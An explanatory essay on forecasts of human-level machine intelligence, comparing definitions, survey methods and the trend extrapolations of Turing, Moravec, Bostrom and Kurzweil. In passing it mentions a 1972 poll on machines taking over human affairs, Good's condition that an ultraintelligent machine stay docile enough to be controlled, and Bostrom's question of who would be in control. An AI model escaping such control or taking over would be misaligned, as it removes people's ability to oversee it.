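# Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence since Kurzweil and Bostrom, and what they predict for society

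## What is forecast, and two ways of forecasting it

An artificial intelligence (AI) timeline is a forecast of when machines will reach a stated level of ability. It can be a single year or a spread of probability over many years. Most timelines are about when machines will match people at most or all of the work people do, and researchers have proposed dates for this since the field began in the 1950s.

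Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom represent two ways of forecasting such dates. Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, extrapolates trends in computing to a level he considers equal to the human brain, and he expects people to merge with the machines that follow. Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford, gives probabilities based partly on polls of experts, and cares more about what happens once the machines exist. Comparing their dates is useful only if we know which event each date refers to.

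### Which event the date belongs to

The term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) comes from a 2012–13 poll. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain that they wanted to avoid old disputes, and that "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" were already associated with particular camps. They thought "human-level intelligence" was hard to pin down and likely to put off the people they hoped to poll. They defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", though one expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a typical human is.

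AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, kept the term HLMI but gave it a stricter definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The same survey has a separate question on *full automation of labor* (FAOL), which applies that standard to occupations.

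| Term | How much of human work | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2012–13 poll | Most professions | At least as well as a typical human | Not mentioned |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Every task | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers |
| FAOL, AI Impacts | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers |

A hospital nurse keeps charts, works out doses, notices when a patient is getting worse, finds veins, and lifts and calms patients. Machines might one day do the work of a typical worker in most professions, such as accounting, translation, programming and lorry driving, while no robot can safely turn a frail patient in bed. HLMI would then have arrived by the 2012–13 definition, which requires only "most" professions. It would not have arrived by the AI Impacts definition, because a task would remain, and FAOL would not have arrived either, because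 nursing would remain as an occupation.

A hospital robot that nurses as well as a typical nurse but costs three times as much to run would count under Müller and Bostrom's wording but not under the AI Impacts wording. A robot that was both better and cheaper than a nurse would pass the AI Impacts test even if the law barred it from the wards, because respondents had to judge what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it. They also had to ignore any part of a job where being human is itself an advantage (the survey's example is sitting on a jury), so a patient's preference for a human nurse would probably not count against the robot.

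Each definition is still somewhat vague. Müller and Bostrom conceded afterwards that they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. Nursing, for example, is one profession on the list but employs a great many workers. In the AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast puts FAOL some seventy years after HLMI, even though a job looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap is there. The time needed to deploy the machines does not explain it, because the survey question told respondents to consider only capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation drafted largely by language models, wrongly describes FAOL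 as requiring economic deployment as well.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an even looser term. Sarma and colleagues use it mainly for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the 2012–13 idea of HLMI. They also list rival definitions: matching a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, pursuing complex goals without being told how to reach them, and automating nearly all AI research. The related term *transformative AI* refers to systems that change the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, regardless of their test performance. A machine could meet several of these definitions and still be no use on a hospital ward, so a forecast date for AGI is not very informative without a definition.

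*Superintelligence* lies beyond all of these thresholds. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things no individual can, they are not intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. The definition covers only intellect, so a superintelligence could be better than any nurse at planning a patient's care without being able to do physical tasks such as lifting the patient.

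The *Singularity* is a change in human life more than a level of machine ability, so there is no test for it like whether a robot can work as a nurse. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, describes it as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth rates remain finite in his account, despite the word's mathematical meaning, but become steep enough to look vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, said he intended a comparison with the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary past which an outside observer has difficulty seeing.

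### Reading a 10%, 50% or 90% year

A probability forecast usually comes as three years, each paired with a probability. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that HLMI will exist by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100, which leaves a 10% chance that it still will not exist then. Her forecast is consistent with arrival in 2035 or 2090, so 2050 is not a predicted arrival date. A single forecast of this kind is therefore very hard to prove wrong. A forecaster's reliability can be judged only over many resolved questions, which Sarma and colleagues say this field lacks.

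Combining many people's answers requires a further choice, between the median (the middle answer) and the mean (the sum divided by the number of answers). If five people give 50% years of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 5000, the median is 2040, but the single answer of 5000 pulls the mean to 2633. Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick any year from 2012 to 5000, and they report a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for the 50% mark. The mean was later than the median at every probability because respondents could pick years far in the future but not years in the past.

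Respondents could also tick "never", and the averages omit those answers. This hardly matters at the 50% mark, where only 4.1% ticked it. At the 90% mark 16.5% did, so the reported 90% year describes only the respondents who named one. A median could have included the "never" answers by ranking them after every year, but a mean cannot include them.

Grace and colleagues combine answers differently. They fit a smooth curve of probability against time to each respondent's three points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average crosses 50%. For HLMI, that year is 2047. It need not be the middle respondent's answer, so it is not directly comparable with Müller and Bostrom's 2040. The averaged curve may also match nobody's view. If one respondent is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2100, the average is 50% for the seventy years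 in between, although neither respondent has any doubt. Grace and colleagues also asked the question in two ways. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and half gave probabilities for fixed years. The second group's forecasts were systematically later.

In both HLMI questions, respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This excludes a large war, a devastating pandemic or an economic collapse, so the answers are earlier than an all-things-considered forecast would be. How much earlier depends on how likely one thinks such a disruption is. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 under this condition, and who also sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent it until after that date, should put the unconditional chance at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The wording is ambiguous in other cases. If a government deliberately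 halted AI research, a respondent who approved of the halt might not call the disruption negative. In the AI Impacts survey, the condition was stated only for the HLMI question, so the HLMI and FAOL dates rest on different assumptions.

### A trend and a threshold, or a distribution and its aftermath

The Kurzweil style is trend extrapolation. The forecaster chooses something measurable that has grown at a steady rate, such as computing power per dollar, then chooses a threshold that stands for human ability and works out when the trend will reach it. For a quantity that doubles at regular intervals the sum is short:

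arrival year = present year + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

If the threshold is a thousand times the present level, the trend needs about ten doublings to reach it, which takes ten years at one doubling a year and fifteen at one every eighteen months. A forecaster who has underestimated the brain's computing power a thousandfold therefore has to add only another ten doublings, or ten to fifteen years. Kurzweil uses the example of lily pads on a lake to show how the same doubling can catch people unprepared. The pads double every few days, and the lake's owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of it. Seven doublings later, they cover the whole lake.

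The calculation assumes that the doubling will continue. Kurzweil's reason for expecting this is the *law of accelerating returns*, his claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he presented Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a computer chip, as one case of a general pattern in evolutionary processes. He derives the dates he is known for from such trends. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives them as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a person can and 2045 for the Singularity.

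When a forecast extrapolates a trend to a threshold, readers can see the reasoning and dispute either the trend or the threshold. The weakness of this method is that the quantity measured may not reflect the ability that matters. A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right software to do the work of a nurse or even a clerk. Sarma and colleagues make the same criticism of test scores. They add that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

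The Bostrom style begins with a distribution over dates and treats it as a preliminary. In the 2012–13 questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom first asked respondents for the three years. They then told respondents to suppose that HLMI exists, and asked how likely it was that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within two years, or within thirty, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. In his own work, Bostrom goes on to ask who or what would be in control by then. That question applies less to Kurzweil's forecast, since he expects no distinction between human and machine after the Singularity, although his book does have a chapter on dangers.

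Such distributions often come from expert elicitation, which means asking informed people for dates or probabilities and pooling the answers. Experts can consider factors that no single curve includes, such as how hard the missing software will be to write. But the pooled answers don't show the experts' reasoning, and Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. Müller and Bostrom say they collected their results to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions.

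The labels are informal, and neither man uses only one method. In the 1990s, Bostrom extended Moore's law to predict when computers would match the brain's processing power. He used two estimates of that power, which differ a thousandfold, and got dates from 2004 to 2008 for the lower and from 2015 to 2024 for the higher. Unlike Kurzweil, he thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and that a forecaster looking further ahead would have to ask what is physically feasible. Many later forecasts mix the two styles. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020, which Sarma and colleagues call the most influential of its kind, projects computing power towards thresholds based on the brain and reports a probability distribution with a median around 2050.

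Extending a trend or building a model does not reliably produce early dates either. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which the medians of forecasts from explicit models ranged from 2052 to beyond the year 3000, while the medians of judgment-based forecasts fell between 2039 and 2060. The comparison is rough because the forecasts had different targets.

### Arrival, takeoff and social change

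At least three questions need separate answers: when HLMI arrives, how fast machine ability grows afterwards, and how fast society changes. People often treat a date for HLMI as a date for everything that might come with it.

Growth after HLMI arrives is called *takeoff*. The argument for a fast takeoff is that machines able to do research could design better machines, which could then do the same, and this would produce an *intelligence explosion*. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about a specific version of the argument, that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Someone can expect HLMI soon and still reject this argument, for instance because experiments take time however clever the experimenter, or expect HLMI late and a takeoff that takes months.

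A capability can exist long before it changes society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the date ordinary products and workplaces use it and the date it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor before 2045 may both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but the number of users is weak evidence of how much work it has taken over from people. A robot nurse would still need a manufacturer, a licence, an insurer and a hospital with money to buy it.

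The order of events is not fixed either. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires machines that can do research, but they need not be able to do physical work such as lifting a patient. Machine ability could therefore start to rise steeply before HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, exists. A correct forecast of HLMI would then give the date of a late stage of the takeoff, not its beginning.

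## The first dates, the first poll and the first hardware estimates (1950 to 1998)

When few digital computers existed, Alan Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, proposed an *imitation game* in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits could play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

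This is a much lower bar than HLMI. The machine has to fool interrogators for only five minutes and in only three games out of ten, while an interrogator who tossed a coin would be wrong in about five. Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine meeting their definition of HLMI would very likely pass a Turing test, but a machine could pass one without being able to do most jobs. The game also deliberately excludes physical abilities.

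Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", but he did estimate the hardware required. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought that most of this storage held visual impressions, so 10⁹ digits should be enough for the imitation game. The Manchester computer he worked with held about 165,000, and he thought 10⁷ was already practicable. He did not see speed as an obstacle, because electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

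That left programming, which Turing considered the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never threw anything away. That comes to about 10⁹ digits, but Turing took the fifty years as given and worked out the number of programmers, so the calculation is no evidence for the date. It also covers only the length of the program, and nobody knew what the program should contain. Turing wanted a quicker method and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

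### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, gave much shorter timelines. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. His best-known forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study of early predictions in their original context, dates it to 1960.

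Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This seems only half right, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines can also do. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary, for example, still does better to leave the typing to him. Simon did predict that machines would be able to do all work by about 1980. That would satisfy the 2012–13 definition of HLMI but not the AI Impacts one, because he did not expect machines to be the cheaper choice for every job.

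Early researchers were optimistic partly because they thought a program that played great chess would reveal principles behind all intelligent behaviour. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

In a 1970 article for *Life* magazine, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as making a far more precise prediction, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that it described robot demonstrations that never happened and that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also called Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that at the time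 he had agreed with a colleague's range of four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. The 1970 quotation is therefore weak evidence of what Minsky believed, although his own words from 1967 were also optimistic.

These forecasts may not represent the field. Most early AI publications gave no date, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was a long way off, if it ever arose.

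I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more interested in what such a machine would do next. His argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), runs as follows:

1. An *ultraintelligent machine* is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
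3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached a condition to the last step, that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The third step is fairly strong. If people can design the first such machine, and it is better at design than they are, it can probably design something better than itself. The fourth step also requires the improvements to keep coming without getting much smaller or slower. If the difficulty of finding each improvement grows faster than the machines' ability, progress levels off. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong for these premises. Bostrom later put the balance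 between effort and difficulty into an equation for takeoff.

The passages that Muehlhauser collected show that Good kept changing his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he put the intelligence explosion in 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century, and in 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years. His 1970 date was sixteen years later than his 1962 date, although the two do not refer to quite the same event.

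Good based the 1978 date on an analogy with evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only a million of those years were spent in human form, so Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine equal to a baby to cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton to cost only slightly more than that. But the time evolution took is a poor guide to how hard engineers will find each stage.

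### Michie's poll and the Lighthill report

In the first known poll, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Michie reported their answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Muehlhauser gives the rounded results as 27% for twenty years or less, 32% for twenty to fifty years and 42% for more than fifty.

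Müller and Bostrom print different figures for the same poll, with 1% for ten years, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people mislabeled as percentages in the table. Converted to percentages, they give 29% for twenty years or less, 31% for fifty and 40% for more than fifty, which is close to Muehlhauser's version.

In either version, the median respondent expected human-level machines between 1992 and 2022. Respondents do not seem to have been asked how confident they were, so "fifty years" could have been one person's best guess and another's safe upper limit. Even so, their answers are much more cautious than Simon's. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong.

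The poll also had a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie does not give the number who answered, so the split among all 67 respondents could be different. Most respondents also thought that achieving the goals of machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than let it wither. Someone could consistently expect this benefit and still see a serious chance of disaster.

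Michie treated the poll only as a sample of opinion. He wrote that an objective basis for forecasting was "lacking at present" and that all anyone could do was record such samples. He also described a working party that met in Italy in June 1972 and considered a less dramatic danger, that city dwellers would come to depend for electricity, policing and banking on automated systems that nobody could fully understand or control. Possible countermeasures included auditing the programs. The group also expected benefits, including factories that could make one-off goods again and computer aids that would let hobbyists build their own houses.

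Michie's article appeared in February 1973, before the publication of James Lighthill's survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government based its decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities on the Lighthill report. Many in the profession were already more cautious than Simon and Minsky before this outsider's report appeared, since nearly three quarters of the poll's respondents thought that human-level machines were more than twenty years away.

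Muehlhauser concludes that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The commercial excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions in a narrow area. He examined a collection of predictions that has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's, and two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

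### From the retina to a date

In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge also based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous few decades. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His event is broader than HLMI because it also includes people who became superhuman through biology or very close links with computers.

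Moravec calculated a threshold for the hardware trend from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that turns light into nerve signals. It was a convenient choice because robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, starts from about a million nerve fibres that leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

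1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. In a version quoted by the Foresight Institute, he compared weights instead. The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuitry 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000, and he rounded the result up to 10¹⁴.

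The multiplication assumes that brain tissue does about as much useful computing everywhere as it does in the retina. Bostrom thought that if anything this made the estimate too high, because evolution had probably optimised a basic function like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought. The rest of the brain should therefore contain more redundancy and be easier to replace with efficient software. He later added that a similar calculation for early auditory processing had given the same total. But early auditory processing is also an early stage of a sense, and nobody could make the same comparison for reasoning because no program reasoned as well as a person.

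The second half of Moravec's method projects how quickly computing power gets cheaper. The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), compared with the 100 million he thought were needed to match the brain, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s. A rough check gives similar dates. By his figures, personal computers had passed 100 MIPS in 1997, so they needed to become about a million times faster, or double in speed about twenty times. They would get there in 2017 with one doubling a year, or in 2027 with one every eighteen months.

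Moravec used cheap machines because he thought AI programs improve as fast as researchers get access to better hardware. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he attributed the slow progress of earlier decades to a lack of computing power. Computing power per dollar had risen quickly, but AI researchers had moved from ten-million-dollar machines in the 1960s to personal computers in the 1990s, so their programs had remained limited to about 1 MIPS, which he compared to an insect's brain. This would explain why AI stagnated, but it does not show that faster machines were all the field needed.

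### Bostrom's case for the first third of the century

Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his lower estimate of the computing power needed. For an upper estimate he counted the signals passing through the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second and thought the true requirement could not be much higher. He thought it might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together to make a signal detectable above the noise, and one efficient program might replace a whole group.

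The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. The lower estimate was about six doublings away and the upper one about sixteen, which gave him hardware dates of 2004–2008 and 2015–2024. He added up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to machines that powerful.

For the software, Bostrom proposed copying the brain's learning methods and letting the machine learn from experience as a child does. He argued that this could work because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is flexible and doesn't need separate, complicated inborn circuitry for every ability. When experimenters rerouted visual nerves into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, the auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Researchers might therefore need to discover only a few learning rules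 and a fairly simple starting structure. This evidence doesn't show how long the discovery would take. Bostrom estimated fifteen years, or 2012, and called it "a wild guess".

He then argued that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, partly for the reason Good had given. One machine could also copy another's skills without repeating its training, and faster chips would make the machines think faster even without new software. He expected development to continue even if nobody could guarantee that the machines would be safe, because the commercial and military rewards were so large.

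In his abstract, Bostrom said he was outlining a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, which many readers would take as a prediction. In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He had already noted in 2005 that a supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate for the brain without any dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This was consistent with his argument, which allowed more time for developing the software and for researchers to get access to the hardware. A project to simulate brain tissue in more biological detail implied that a whole brain would require about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a hundred times his upper estimate.

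### Measured hardware and assumed software

Turing, Vinge, Moravec and Bostrom all had measurements of computer hardware, and Moravec and Bostrom also calculated explicitly how much would be needed. All four treated software much more loosely. Turing divided an assumed program length among sixty programmers, Moravec expected performance to keep pace with hardware, and Bostrom guessed. Simon and Good relied still more on judgement, without even a hardware calculation behind their dates. Kurzweil later estimated the brain's computing power himself and extended the same kind of hardware trend.

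A thousandfold error in the hardware estimate shifts such a forecast by only ten to fifteen years. There was no comparable curve for software, and a missing idea could delay the result by any length of time. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, said in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and that it would take between five and 500 years.

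## Kurzweil's exponential trends and the dates 2029 and 2045 (1999 to 2024)

Kurzweil began studying technology trends because he was an inventor. He thinks most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, even when the engineers can make them work. From the 1970s he modelled how fast processors, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design products around the parts that would be available when he finished them. In the 1980s he started using these models to look decades ahead.

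In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) repeated that date and gave 2045 for the Singularity. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. The numbers he based these dates on have changed over that time, and some of the changes should have moved the 2045 date a long way.

### The law of accelerating returns

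Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made four main claims:

1. Evolution, whether of organisms or of technology, uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so it speeds up exponentially.
2. As a process becomes more productive, people put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, improves exponentially only until its potential runs out.
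4. A new method then takes over, and the exponential growth continues.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last, so the growth began before integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat ones.

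The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a limit. Kurzweil accepts this for individual methods but argues that a new method starts its own S-curve as the old one flattens, so the combined curve keeps rising, and that this has already happened at least four times in computing. He doesn't expect the physical limits of computation to matter this century. The four transitions show that computing can keep improving after one technology reaches its limit, but four is a small sample. Demand for faster machines gives engineers a reason to look for a replacement, but they may not find one in time.

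The evidence is weaker outside computing. Kurzweil points out that the first steps of life took billions of years, the evolution of humanoids took millions, and early inventions such as the wheel took tens of thousands, while the World Wide Web spread within a few years. Modis also objected to arguments from selected milestones. People know recent history in more detail, so a list drawn up in 1901 would probably also have had its last entries bunched together. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil plotted lists from fifteen sources and found the same acceleration, but all fifteen could share a bias towards recent events.

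Kurzweil concludes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That total counts each decade at the rate reached by its end. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000 years. Both numbers are hard to interpret because nobody has a unit for measuring a year's progress.

### How much depends on a rising growth rate

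Kurzweil turned the law into equations in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V = c₁c₂W

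Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, like a bank balance at compound interest. Kurzweil then adds the resources spent on computing, N = c₃e^(c₄t), which also grow exponentially, and assumes that they speed up discovery:

dW/dt = c₂NV

W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃ ÷ c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

The result is a *double exponential*, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

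This model leaves out the possibility that discoveries get harder. If they get harder in proportion to existing knowledge (W), we have to divide the rate of discovery by W. Knowledge then grows only about as fast as spending, and the doubling time stops shrinking. Kurzweil calls his own assumption conservative, because separate innovations multiply each other's effects.

The choice between these assumptions has to come from data. Kurzweil reported in 2005 that the doubling time of computing power per dollar had fallen from three years in the early 1900s to two around mid-century, and to one by the time he wrote. He fitted this formula:

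calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

According to the formula, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2023, which is his estimate for one human brain. In about 2049 it buys 10²⁶, enough for ten billion brains. That is an increase of 10¹⁰, and log₂(10¹⁰) is about 33, so the formula fits 33 doublings into 26 years. The same increase takes much longer if the doubling time stays constant:

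| Doubling time | Years for 33 doublings | Year reached, starting from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months throughout | 44 | 2067 |
| 12 months throughout | 33 | 2056 |
| Falling from 11 months to 8 (the 2005 formula) | 26 | 2049 |

Kurzweil's later figures fit the first row. In his 2024 book, he puts the doubling time at about sixteen months and estimates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. The 2005 formula required an increase of more than 200,000 times by 2023.

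Computing power per dollar is also lower than Kurzweil forecast. In a 2024 Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he gave the latest figure as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about a seventieth of the 10¹⁶ he had expected by 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a retrospective essay on his 2005 book, also finds his data two orders of magnitude below the forecast. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months from this lower level, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing in about 2031 and ten billion brains' worth in about 2075.

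In the Science Friday interview, Kurzweil called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line on such a graph means a constant doubling time, so he was no longer describing the rising growth rate that the 2049 date requires. His figures for 1939 and for the latest machine imply an average doubling time of about a year and a half, only slightly longer than the recent doubling time of sixteen months.

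These figures are for the computing that a fixed sum buys. A company can get more by spending more, so a seventyfold shortfall need not delay the first machine with a brain's worth of computing by much. But on the steady trend the shortfall grows to about a millionfold by 2049, which no plausible budget would make up for.

### The brain estimate and the missing software

To estimate the brain's computing power, Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the 2005 book he used 10¹⁶, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. He also estimated that a simulation including the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection would need 10¹⁹. With the higher figure, the required hardware would arrive eight or nine years later on his 2005 curve, or about thirteen years later at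 a steady sixteen months per doubling.

In the recent Science Friday interview, Kurzweil said that matching people would take about a trillion (10¹²) calculations per second, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier figures. It is ten thousand times less than the 10¹⁶ he gave in 2005. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, since he quotes the trend that way, but $1,000 would then buy 10¹⁵, still a tenth of the 2005 figure.

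The projection in the 2001 essay also changes units. From 2000 onwards, it counts the type of calculation used by neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Kurzweil considered these calculations at least a hundred times cheaper than a conventional computer's, and he estimated that the change was worth about six years of progress. He made it because he wanted to know the cost of imitating a brain, but it means that the curve after 2000 does not simply continue the measured one.

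Kurzweil has long accepted that hardware isn't enough, and in 2001 he described several ways to get the software. One was to train large neural networks and let them learn by reading. Another, which he found the most compelling and relied on in his 2005 book, was to copy the design of the brain. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument, the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year, and researchers were quick to turn the data into working models. He concluded that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially and would be good enough by the end of the 2020s.

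As AI Impacts points out, Kurzweil never measured this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so the argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time. A database can also double in size without anyone understanding the brain twice as well. His timetable also had little slack. In 2001 he thought the most practical way to capture every important detail was to send robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries, and he expected this technology by 2030 and the software by 2029.

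Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized this part of the forecast in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that the software for human-level AI would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They did not expect human-level AI by 2045, because gaining enough understanding by then would require a massive acceleration of science, and they expected a *complexity brake* instead. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so understanding its structure gets harder as scientists learn more.

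Kurzweil (2011) replied the same month in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay and did not address the arguments in his book. In it, he had cited existing models of neurons and of substantial brain regions as evidence that people can understand their own brains. He had also argued that a powerful design can be short, since the genetic difference between chimpanzees and people is only a few hundred thousand bytes.

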